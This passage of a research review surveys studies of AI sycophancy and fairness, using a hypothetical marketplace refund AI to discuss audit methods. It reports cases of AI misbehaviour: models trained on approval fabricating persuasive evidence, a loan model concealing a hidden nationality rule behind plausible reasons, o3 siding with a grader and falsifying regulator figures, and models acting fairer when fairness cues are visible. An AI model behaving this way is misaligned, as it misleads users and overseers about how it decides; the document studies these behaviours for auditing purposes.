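| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they had not become careless. On the reading task, the trained model invented evidence for wrong answers, and people found it more convincing than the evidence the untrained model invented. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

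Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers only. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and people accepted far fewer additional wrong answers than after the original training. This suggests that the original rewards, rather than further training in itself, had made errors more persuasive. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because the training didn't reward good ones, and many evaluators marked themselves unsure.

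Researchers trying to build on this work later found serious faults in the reading task. The training code gave the model only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. The researchers had another language model check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the questions, and it rated most of them insufficient. The reward models received none of the story. Wen and colleagues list the inputs for the task-specific version as the question, the options, the answer and the argument. With so little information, training could reward hardly anything except a persuasive argument. When the researchers repeated the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

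The researchers then repaired the version based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the model and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together, reversing the original result. When they removed most of the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it no longer fell during training. So the missing text mattered a lot, but the newer model or the added reasoning must explain part of the reversal.

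The researchers re-ran only this one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, the code had cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the more credible, although its reward was a proxy for human checking rather than a record of what people approved.

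The original team replied that training systems often shorten texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long article. A rater comparing refund letters may well be in that position and never open the buyer's video. But the marketplace's AI can examine the video, whereas the model in the original reading task usually could not have found the right answer even if it had been rewarded for doing so. That part of the experiment is therefore better evidence of what training does when a model can do little except persuade than of whether training leads a model to neglect evidence it could have used.

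### Where does flattery come from?

Users like sycophantic answers, so human ratings are an obvious possible cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by measuring sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of small models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. Each model went through pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, and then preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

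One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Another measured how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated. The last combined several forms of flattery in personal advice, such as validating the user and accepting a doubtful premise. Scores in the table are percentages, and higher means more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final version |
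|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
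| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the score after fine-tuning was at least 92 per cent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after fine-tuning, 11.7 points, came during OLMo 3's reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which does not use human approval.

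The 92 per cent figure slightly understates the role of preference training on the opinion test. A neutral model would side with users half the time, so only the excess over 50 per cent indicates sycophancy. For Tülu 3, that excess was 34.8 points after fine-tuning and 42.0 after preference training. By this measure, about 83 per cent of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which added a noticeable amount.

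Yang and colleagues also looked for flattery in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In all three families, preferred answers activated it more than rejected ones, so the preference data favoured flattery to some extent. But fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the four datasets that activated the pattern most in each family were all fine-tuning datasets.

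This doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples, so the small models may have learned a manner that human raters had rewarded in other models. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the larger models' developers have not published their training recipes. The averages may also hide opposite changes on different questions, like those Shapira and colleagues found.

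In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade answers from three datasets of human preferences. They counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim needed correction or qualification.

In all three collections, raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user more often than the one that agreed less. The gap, as a share of all pairs, was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathered choices from people in five countries. In all three, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Raters' preference for agreement was also often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

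False claims about morality or personal relationships are the category closest to a quarrel between a buyer and a seller. On these, Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Whether approval rewards flattery seems to depend on who gives it and what they are asked to judge. The datasets also contained different questions, so the raters and their instructions may not explain the whole difference.

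Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, so their audit shows what raters rewarded but not how much a model would learn from it. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model on scores from an AI judge that followed written instructions. They chose 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. For each value, one set of instructions emphasised it and another emphasised its opposite. The instructions emphasising social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

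After 1,000 steps of training, the models wrongly agreed with users in 39.9 per cent of cases when the judge emphasised the value, and in 36.9 per cent when it emphasised the opposite. The rate was higher with the value emphasised for all 20 values, and the gap grew as training went on. Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects, increasing the rate in some cases and reducing it in others, so the result shows that a well-meant instruction can increase sycophancy, but not that most do. A developer who told a judge to reward letters that make both parties feel heard would run a similar risk if the judge took this to mean that letters should not tell anyone they are wrong.

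Sycophancy also changed without further training. Across 14 models, inserting a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. Giving a marketplace's AI a customer's history might therefore change how the AI treats that customer's claims, regardless of what raters preferred during training.

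The two studies conflict less than the dispute about sycophancy suggests. Both found a modest preference for agreement in the data, and Yang and colleagues found that much of the sycophancy was present before the models trained on such data. A model may likewise learn fairness cues, such as saying it has weighed both sides, by imitating examples, and preference training may then change the habit only slightly. If so, developers could not remove empty assurances just by correcting the ratings.

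### Bias that raters cannot see

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, studied a fault closer to unfair treatment. They tested whether preference training changes a model's bias against speakers of African American English. Their test compares how likely the model is to describe a speaker with a given word, such as a personality trait or a job, after reading the same message in African American English and in Standard American English. For word t, the score is

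q(t) = average of log [ p(t | African American English) / p(t | Standard American English) ]

A positive score means the model associates the word more with African American English. The bias is covert because the text never mentions race. To measure overt bias, the researchers replaced the messages with explicit racial labels.

Researchers used three methods to train Meta's Llama 3 8B on human choices between more and less helpful or harmless answers. The model's covert associations kept the same overall pattern under all three, while its overt ones changed more easily. Training Mistral, a model from another company, also left its covert associations largely unchanged. In some cases, training strengthened the covert bias. When the messages in the two dialects differed in content, almost every model associated less prestigious jobs with African American English, though the differences in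 content could explain some of that.

Heavier training did not simply remove the problem. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which was trained much more heavily, had a flatter pattern of associations, but it linked the vast majority of traits, good and bad, more strongly to Standard American English.

This would be expected if raters can correct only what they see. A rater may notice an answer that insults a racial group, but can't tell from two answers to one request how the model would have described the same speaker in another dialect. Still, Barnhart and colleagues did not train the models on ratings of fairness, and little in their data would have changed these associations. They also measured word probabilities, which may not predict how a model would decide on a loan or a refund.

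In a preliminary experiment on loan decisions, researchers trained a chat model with 7 billion parameters by rewarding it for approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American. They didn't tell the model this rule, and they let it write out its reasoning before each decision. On 2,000 new applications, the model followed the rule about 99.5 per cent of the time but never gave nationality as a reason.

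The model's reasons sounded like ordinary lending criteria. In one pair of applications, a 65-year-old administrator earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. The model approved the loan when the applicant was Canadian, describing the shortfall as minor, but refused it when the applicant was American, citing a high risk of default. Every other detail was the same. Someone who read only the refusal could have taken it for a careful assessment.

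The model's written reasoning affected its decisions, even though it concealed the rule behind them. The researchers took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality, and made the model decide again with its original reasoning in place. About 85 per cent of the decisions stayed the same. The bias had mostly entered through the way the model described the applicant's finances.

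Approval training did not cause the misleading reasons in the loan experiment, because the researchers rewarded the biased decisions, not reasons that sounded fair. They also tried more defensible criteria, such as education and income, and training only modestly changed how often the model cited them. The experiment shows that a model can give plausible but misleading reasons without any pressure to please a reader. An empty assurance in a refund letter therefore does not by itself show that human ratings produced it. The experiment used one small model and a very simple rule, and a model that depends more on its written reasoning might disclose more.

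### Siding with the grader

The loan model could learn its rule without representing who or what was scoring it, but some models take the grader into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray text suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

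Such transcripts can be misleading, because models may recognise a test. In another case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. To avoid these problems, Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented documents to change their beliefs, as they had in their promise-breaking experiment. This time the conflict was over harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred one style and users the other, and another copy learned the reverse. The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional European law in place of users.

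They tested four versions of o3 from successive points in the same training run as before. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of users, leadership and the law. When the documents set those three against one another, with no grader involved, the versions' preferences changed comparatively little. If the later versions had just absorbed the documents better, those preferences would probably have grown too.

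The pattern also appeared in a second honesty test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a report to a regulator. The documents' description of the grader had only a small effect on how often the early version falsified the figures, but a large effect on how often the late version did.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on programming tests. Averaged over the comparisons involving the grader, the documents shifted one model's choice of style in the grader's favour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before it learned to cheat. For the other model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The method was less reliable with a model that the researchers had trained to please users, because that model still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.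 They attribute this to weak training. If the method exaggerates how much models favour graders, it should do so similarly for early and late versions of o3, so the increase between versions is better evidence than the size of the preference in any one version.

The increase comes from one training run of one family of models, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was a program that scored code, not a person judging whether a decision was fair. The reward model in approval training is an automated grader too, but nobody has shown that training on its scores produces the same tendency.

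The method could be adapted to the refund AI. One copy would learn that graders reward letters that make people feel heard, while the marketplace wants decisions based on evidence. A second copy would learn the reverse. If only the second copy, whose graders reward decisions based on evidence, used the buyer's video, that would suggest the AI was seeking approval.

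## How can one test whether an AI decides fairly, whatever it says?

An auditor can test how an AI decides, without relying on its own account, by giving it two versions of a case that differ in one detail and comparing the rulings. The ruling should stay the same if the detail is irrelevant, such as the tone of the buyer's message, and change if it is decisive, such as the serial number visible in the buyer's video.

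A tester needs to change both details that should affect the AI's decision and details that should not. A marketplace AI that refuses every claim of $100 or more ignores tone, names and hard-luck stories because it ignores everything except the price. It would pass any test that changed only the second kind of detail.

| What the auditor changes | Leventhal's rules involved | What a fair decision-maker does | What the AI with the $100 rule does |
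|---|---|---|---|
| Which party tells the story | Consistency, bias suppression | Rules the same way | Rules the same way |
| Decisive evidence | Accuracy, representativeness | Changes the ruling | Rules the same way |
| Tone or skill of the argument | Bias suppression | Rules the same way | Rules the same way |
| New evidence on appeal | Correctability | Reverses wrong rulings and keeps right ones | Rules the same way |
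| The party's name or group | Consistency, bias suppression | Rules the same way | Rules the same way |
| How openly the file states the party's group | Bias suppression, ethicality | Rules the same way | Rules the same way |

Most published tests look for changes that shouldn't happen. They can expose favouritism, but they can't tell whether anyone got a hearing.

### Swapping the roles

The largest role-swap test is part of a benchmark for sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, started with posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose ones whose writers the forum had cleared. They had GPT-4o retell each story from the side of the other party, whom the forum considered at fault. This gave them 1,591 pairs. The model under test reads each version separately and may answer only that the writer was or was not at fault. Its score is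 the share of pairs in which it clears both writers:

S = (1/N) × Σ c(original) × c(retold)

Here N is the number of pairs, and c is 1 if the model clears the writer and 0 if it doesn't, so a pair counts only when the model clears both.

The 11 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, cleared both sides in 48 per cent of pairs on average. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 per cent for GPT-5 and 68 per cent for the smallest Llama model. Two people in a quarrel could therefore each consult the same model and come away believing that a neutral adviser agreed with them.

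Because the model gives only a verdict, courtesy can't affect the score. ELEPHANT also has measures of manner, in which GPT-4o checks full replies for features such as emotional validation. *FIGS* (2026) criticises these measures for counting appropriate warmth as sycophancy. Naveed and Fain found that instructing a model to be objective changed its manner more than its verdicts. The share of replies that validated the user fell from 78 to 50 per cent, but the share of disputes in which the model cleared both sides fell by only about 5 points.

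The score counts only the pairs in which a model clears both sides. A model that always blames whoever is speaking is just as inconsistent, but it scores zero, the best possible result. Random verdicts can also look like favouritism. A model that cleared 70 per cent of writers at random would clear both sides in 49 per cent of pairs, about the average that Cheng and colleagues found. An auditor should therefore report how often each of the four combinations of verdicts occurs.

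She should also measure how often the verdict changes when the same party tells the same story in slightly different words. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the forum's abbreviation "AITA" with "Am I at fault" changed 21.3 per cent of verdicts. If such a trivial rewording can change verdicts, some of the changes in a role-swap test will have nothing to do with who is speaking.

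The retelling is another weak point, because a wrongdoer who leaves out the worst of what they did describes a milder case, and a model can reasonably clear them. Alexis Wang found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52 per cent of the retold posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings reduced the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. In a refund dispute, the auditor can avoid this problem by keeping the file identical and changing only which party the AI is talking to.

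The results also depend on how people reach the model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran 1,000 of the pairs through four companies' consumer apps and developer interfaces. ChatGPT cleared both sides 24.2 percentage points more often in the app. DeepSeek did so in 43.0 per cent of pairs in the app and 82.3 per cent through the developer interface. Klem and Peters suggest that the DeepSeek app was more principled than the developer interface, but the app would also have scored lower if it were simply readier to blame everyone.

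They could not tell which features of the apps caused the differences. Companies add their own instructions to consumer products, and a marketplace would do the same. A published score for the underlying model might not apply to the marketplace's system, so the marketplace would have to test that system with its own instructions and customer records in place.

A consistent verdict can still be wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) similarly distinguishes verdicts that stay the same when the order of presentation changes from verdicts that withstand the user's premises or match a reference answer. To learn whether the evidence affected the verdict, the auditor has to change the evidence.

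### Good arguments or good advocates?

A judge must be open to persuasion to give both sides a hearing, but one who always sides with the better lawyer isn't deciding the case on its merits. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured where language models fall between never being persuaded and always siding with the better lawyer. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

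Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words. For each trial, the researchers drew one argument for each side, from two different advocates, and gave both to a model acting as judge. They tested 20 judges, counting the same model with more or less reasoning as two. Each advocate was equally likely to represent either side, so if arguments made no difference, every advocate should have won about half the time. For a pair of advocates, persuadability is

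p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of trials between them. The result is 0 if they won equally often and 0.5 if one of them always won. An advocate who won 75 of 100 trials would give a value of 50/200, or 0.25.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58 and about 70 per cent of the time on average across all pairs of advocates, and between 63 and 90 per cent when the gap between advocates was widest. A party's chances in these cases therefore depended considerably on who wrote its argument.

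A low persuadability score can mean that the judge has formed its own view of the case, or that it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability of all, but its rulings were unstable. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its ruling in 58 per cent of trials, more often than if it had ruled at random. When it heard an argument from only one side, against its first ruling, it switched 82 per cent of the time.

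Order affected the better models too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the steadiest, changed its ruling in 11 per cent of trials. Randomness does not seem to explain most of these reversals, because most models were much more consistent when they decided the same case repeatedly without arguments. The order of the parties is legally irrelevant. A marketplace could check for the same fault by swapping the order of the buyer's and seller's messages.

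It's less clear whether the better advocates won by making better points or by making them more fluently. Suttle and Lillis had each of two advocates argue against a copy of itself, and showed only one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed side won more often in all eight comparisons, at rates from 51 to 68 per cent, which suggests that content mattered. But only one of the eight differences was significant on its own, and they couldn't estimate how much was due to content and how much to rhetoric.

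Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the weakest advocate, but neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges may have been responding to something that lawyers don't consider important.

### A test of voice

Refund disputes allow a cleaner test than split appeals because the marketplace's written policy makes some evidence decisive. The auditor can take a file in which the buyer should win and make a second version in which the serial number in the buyer's video belongs to a different camera. A fair decision-maker would grant the first claim and refuse the second. The auditor can also make a third version that keeps the original evidence but changes the tone, for example by turning a calm message into a rambling and angry one. That version should get the same ruling as the original.

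She then needs to measure how often the ruling changes when the decisive evidence changes, when only the tone changes, and when she submits the same file twice. In this invented example, four decision-makers give very different results.

| Decision-maker | Evidence changes | Only tone changes | Nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence | 90% | 3% | 2% |
| Follows the $100 rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
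| Weighs the evidence but favours polished writing | 90% | 40% | 2% |
| Decides at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No single column is enough. The $100 rule looks ideal if the auditor changes only the tone, and the decision-maker with a weakness for polished writing looks ideal if she changes only the evidence. Without the last column, she might mistake random rulings for responses to what the parties sent. A ruling that changes in the wrong direction should count as a failure, even though it shows that the AI responded to the change.

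The auditor has to test both parties' evidence. An AI might respond to the buyer's video but never consider the seller's photograph, which would give only the buyer a voice. She should also include claims above and below $100, although in practice she wouldn't know a hidden rule's cutoff. She can look for such a rule by checking whether evidence stops affecting decisions at particular prices, for certain products or for customers with certain histories.

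Changing only the tone of a letter takes care, because a calmer letter may also be clearer about dates, which would give the AI a good reason to treat it differently. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should check that both versions state the same facts.

Another useful change is to add confidence without evidence. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether it was acceptable to clean an open wound by pouring water on it. The model answered "acceptable" in all 21 preliminary runs. Adding one line that expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion changed its answer to "wrong", while adding a control message did not change it. The paper presents this example as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how often such reversals happen. In a refund dispute, the equivalent would be adding only the seller's statement that he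 is quite sure the buyer is lying.

The same method can test appeals. Suttle and Lillis did something similar when they showed models their own earlier ruling followed by an argument against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger allowance for reasoning, changed its ruling in 55 per cent of these trials. When it saw the same kind of argument without its earlier ruling, it departed from that ruling in only 11 per cent. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, since the argument came from the user, whom the model could please by giving way. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning showed the opposite pattern, departing from its earlier ruling in 6 per cent of trials when it saw that ruling and 19 per cent when it didn't.

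To test whether appeals correct an AI's mistakes, an auditor should appeal against rulings she knows are right as well as ones she knows are wrong. Only the difference between the two reversal rates shows that appeals correct errors, because an AI that gives way to anyone who complains would also have a high rate of successful appeals. Such an AI would favour people who are willing to complain.

*Judge AI* (Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, by varying a relevant and an irrelevant factor within the same case. It repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges, using a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it, and the defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's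 rulings and sympathy did not, while the human judges showed the opposite pattern.

GPT-4o did better than the judges if the standard is suppressing bias. But this was one case, and a model that ignores sympathy in one setting may be swayed by it in another. A version of GPT-4o cleared both sides in 40 per cent of ELEPHANT's pairs, where each party told the story in their own favour. Perhaps the formal setting of an appeal led the model to act like a textbook judge. A marketplace couldn't rely on either result to predict how the model would treat an upset buyer.

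A voice test shows only that the AI responds to the kinds of evidence the auditor thought of changing. An AI might handle serial numbers well and ignore a repair shop's report. Varying more kinds of evidence helps, but unusual disputes will always be hard to cover, and those are the cases in which a party most needs someone to consider what they say.

### Hiding the sign that fairness is at issue

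An AI might also behave well only when a case looks like a fairness test. Such tests usually state a person's group outright, as in "an African American patient". In ordinary use, a model is more likely to infer the group from a name, a dialect or a medical history. If training has taught the model to be careful around explicit labels, the usual tests will make it look fairer than it is. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, call this "performative compliance".

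The researchers wrote versions of 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options. Human annotators recorded which option would benefit the person described, and almost always agreed. The models then decided each dilemma under three conditions. In the neutral condition, they had no information about the person's race or gender. In the direct condition, a list gave the race and gender of four people, labelled A to D, and the researchers told the model to assume that one of them was the person in the dilemma. In the puzzled condition, the list was replaced by a logic puzzle that had only one solution, with clues such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian".

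The neutral decision serves as the baseline. For each group of people, the researchers calculated

- Favour = the share of decisions against the person that turn in their favour once the model knows who they are
- Against = the share of decisions in the person's favour that turn against them
- Net = Favour − Against
- Cue Visibility Gap = Net (direct) − Net (puzzled)

For women, the average net figure was +2.8 percentage points with labels and −0.9 with puzzles, a gap of 3.7 points. A positive gap means the model treated the group better when it could read the label.

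Shafiei and colleagues tested 14 models but left one out of the averages because it failed to answer most of the questions. Across the other 13, replacing race and gender labels with the hardest puzzles raised the rate of decisions turning against the person by 4.4 percentage points, and the rate turning in their favour by 0.9. If the puzzles had only made the models more erratic, both rates might have risen by similar amounts. Wrong solutions don't explain the result either, because all but one model worked out both race and gender correctly in at least 93 per cent of the hardest cases, and counting only correct solutions didn't change the result.

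The pattern did not hold for every model. GPT-4o (−4.0 points) and two others had negative gaps, meaning they treated people better when their identity was hidden in a puzzle. A small Qwen model had the largest gap, 10.6 points. The researchers used a sign test, which counts only how many models moved in each direction. For every group, more models moved against the group than in its favour, but the result was statistically significant only for women, with 11 of the 13 models moving against them (p = 0.022). With eight groups tested, one p-value that low could well arise by chance.

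The effort of solving a puzzle may also affect decisions. To check, the researchers gave six models equally difficult puzzles about favourite numbers and letters, and conveyed race and gender through first names instead. In three small models, this reproduced between 85 and 100 per cent of the original gap. Solving a puzzle apparently caused most of what looked like performative compliance in those models.

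For DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the substitute puzzles reproduced only 19 and 33 per cent of the gap. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that hiding the label mattered more in these models. But the substitute puzzles hid the label too, since a first name only suggests race or gender. If hiding the label were enough to produce the gap, the names should have had a larger effect. The models may have made little use of the names, or the gap may depend on working out a person's identity by logic, which rarely happens outside experiments.

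A positive gap also may not always mean less fairness. With labels, the models favoured women slightly compared with the neutral baseline, and with puzzles they disfavoured them slightly. A decision-maker who ignored gender would match the baseline both times. Part of the gap for women therefore comes from losing an advantage that strict consistency would not have given them. The rise in decisions against people is more worrying, because it means that knowing someone's identity more often led the models to deny them a favourable decision.

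Shafiei and colleagues describe the problem as one of models knowing they are being evaluated, but they measured only the models' decisions, so none of this shows that the models recognised a test. The marketplace could still use their basic method. An auditor could run some cases that openly raise the possibility of discrimination and others that suggest the customer's background only through a name or delivery address. She could also submit test disputes through ordinary customer accounts, so that nothing in the file sets them apart. Comparing the decisions could show whether the AI weighs evidence only in disputes that look like an audit.

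### Scoring what the AI does

A refund letter can describe careful treatment that the system did not give, so the auditor should also look at what the system does. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for models that screen job applicants, recommend loans and assess patients. Each model received sets of six profiles that were identical except for the name, which was chosen to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model had to make a decision and give a score. Sometimes it decided directly, and sometimes it was told to reason first, to simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, or to request more information if needed.

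Four models made 7,909 decisions, and names mostly had no detectable effect. The exceptions were four combinations of model and instructions, all in hiring. The effects there were small, between 0.16 and 0.31 of the scores' standard deviation from run to run. White men's names received the lowest scores, contrary to the usual expectation. Two other combinations had unusually wide differences between groups, but in no consistent order, so the researchers don't rely on them.

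In an earlier draft, they had inferred a substantial disparity because the range of scores across six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same profile. But six random numbers spread out more than two do, on average. If scores vary only through normally distributed noise, the expected range is 2.53 standard deviations for six scores and 1.13 for two, so even an entirely fair model would produce a ratio of about 2.25. A marketplace that compared its best- and worst-treated groups of customers would also have to correct for the number of groups.

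Despite its name, AgentFairBench doesn't test actions in the full sense. Each decision is a single reply from the model, no loan is issued, and a model that requests more information never receives any. Names also suggest social class, so a difference in decisions between names wouldn't necessarily be about race. And because every profile in a set contains the same evidence, a model that ignored all the evidence would pass.

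In the marketplace, an auditor could check the system's logs to see whether the AI opened the buyer's video before refusing her claim, and whether it paid the refunds it promised. Opening the video doesn't prove that it affected the decision, but if the AI never opened it, the assurance that it weighed both sides is false.

People can also be treated differently even when they receive the same decision. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and a Llama model by asking for career advice in 30 situations, varying whether the user was younger or older, male or female, and born in the United States or an immigrant. Neither model refused to help, but GPT-4 hedged significantly more with younger men, using words such as "might" and "could", and the Llama model's emotional tone varied with the user's identity.

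Differences in tone affect the respect that people look for when they judge their standing, and they could have practical effects. For example, an AI might tell one buyer that she can appeal and another that she might possibly consider it. Both have the same right, but the second gets less encouragement to use it. However, the researchers measured tone by counting words from fixed lists, so they don't know whether anyone got worse advice. Hedging can also be more honest when the advice is uncertain.

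Tone is an even less reliable guide when an AI produces a whole deliberation, as when Morla and colleagues had one model simulate a debate between an advocate and a reviewer. The speakers may all be thoughtful and answer each other but still express only a narrow range of opinion.

That bears on Leventhal's rule of representativeness, because a polite and well-reasoned discussion can't take account of a concern that nobody raises. An auditor would miss the problem if she graded only how well the participants listened to each other. Diversity alone doesn't prove that a deliberation is fair, since a group can air many views and then ignore most of them. To find out which views affect the decision, she would have to repeat the test she used on the buyer's video, this time changing one participant's contribution, running the discussion again and checking whether the decision changes.

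## How can perceived and substantive fairness be measured in one experiment?

An auditor can find out how an AI decides refund disputes by changing the evidence, and a survey can measure how fair buyers and sellers think the process was. Researchers need to take both measurements on the same decisions to learn whether those opinions match how the AI actually decides.

MacCoun proposed examining how procedural cues relate to people's beliefs about the process and the outcome, how actual outcomes relate to those beliefs, and how the cues relate to what determines outcomes. If beliefs follow the cues closely but the cues have little to do with what determines outcomes, people have a distorted view of what is happening to them.

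Surveys of real litigants can't easily separate the effects of courtesy from those of attention to evidence, because a judge who listens politely may also read the evidence carefully. An experiment can separate them by assigning the two independently.

### Crossing cues with substance

Suppose researchers set up a mock marketplace and recruit people as buyers and sellers, with $10 at stake in each dispute. Participants learn the true facts, such as whether a camera arrived with a jammed shutter, then write a message and attach evidence. In half the disputes, an AI applies the refund policy to what they send. In the other half, a computer has already picked the winner at random, so nothing they send can affect the outcome.

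The researchers also choose at random which kind of letter announces the ruling. One kind states only the ruling, while the other also thanks both parties, restates their arguments and assures them that the marketplace has weighed both sides. A separate program writes the letters, so a courteous letter reads the same whether or not the evidence counted. Its assurance is false in the half of disputes where the evidence didn't count.

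Participants should go through the procedure rather than read a description of it. MacCoun discusses a 1993 experiment in which Mondak, unable to change how the US Supreme Court behaves, varied only whether he told people it was scrupulous. This did not affect how legitimate they considered the Court, but MacCoun finds the result much less persuasive than those of typical experiments. People may not have believed what Mondak told them about a court they already knew.

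The facts should favour the buyer in half the disputes and the seller in the rest, so that each side wins equally often in every condition. If winners rate a procedure 1.5 points higher than losers do on a seven-point scale, a group with 65 per cent winners would give average ratings 0.45 points higher than a group with 35 per cent, even if both had the same procedure. Researchers should also report winners' and losers' ratings separately, since procedure tends to matter most to people who lose.

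After the ruling, participants rate how fair the procedure was and choose whether to accept the result or give up 50 cents to appeal. The experiment includes the appeal because, as MacCoun notes, people in an interview can say they accept a result without giving anything up. They may also want to look like good losers, and questions about fairness and satisfaction overlap in meaning. But if courtesy leads people to accept wrong refusals, they lose money, so researchers should report acceptance of right and wrong rulings separately.

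The researchers also rerun each dispute with the decisive evidence reversed to see whether the ruling changes. They check each ruling against the facts and the refund policy. In the charity experiment, by contrast, no policy determined whose views should affect the result.

It is also worth asking participants whether the ruling would have been different if they had sent no evidence. A fairness rating is an opinion, but researchers can check this answer by rerunning the dispute without the evidence. If about as many people answer yes when the evidence was ignored as when it decided the case, their beliefs don't depend on whether the evidence mattered.

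The results might look like this invented example.

| Procedure | Perceived fairness (1 to 7) | Rulings that change with the evidence | Correct rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores submissions, no cues | 3.2 | 0% | 50% |
| Ignores submissions, cues | 4.8 | 0% | 50% |
| Uses submissions, no cues | 3.6 | 90% | 95% |
| Uses submissions, cues | 5.2 | 90% | 95% |

Cues raise ratings by 1.6 points whether the procedure ignores submissions (4.8 − 3.2) or uses them (5.2 − 3.6). Using submissions adds only 0.4 points, with or without cues. The courteous procedure that ignores submissions is rated 1.2 points higher than the curt one that uses them, although only half of the courteous procedure's decisions are correct.

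Using submissions adds so little because participants can hardly see it happen. Two people with the same facts, ruling and letter have the same experience, whichever system decided their case. The 0.4 points can therefore come only from the difference in correctness, which participants notice because they know the facts. Using submissions raises the share of correct rulings by 45 percentage points, so a correct ruling must add about 0.9 points (0.4 / 0.45).

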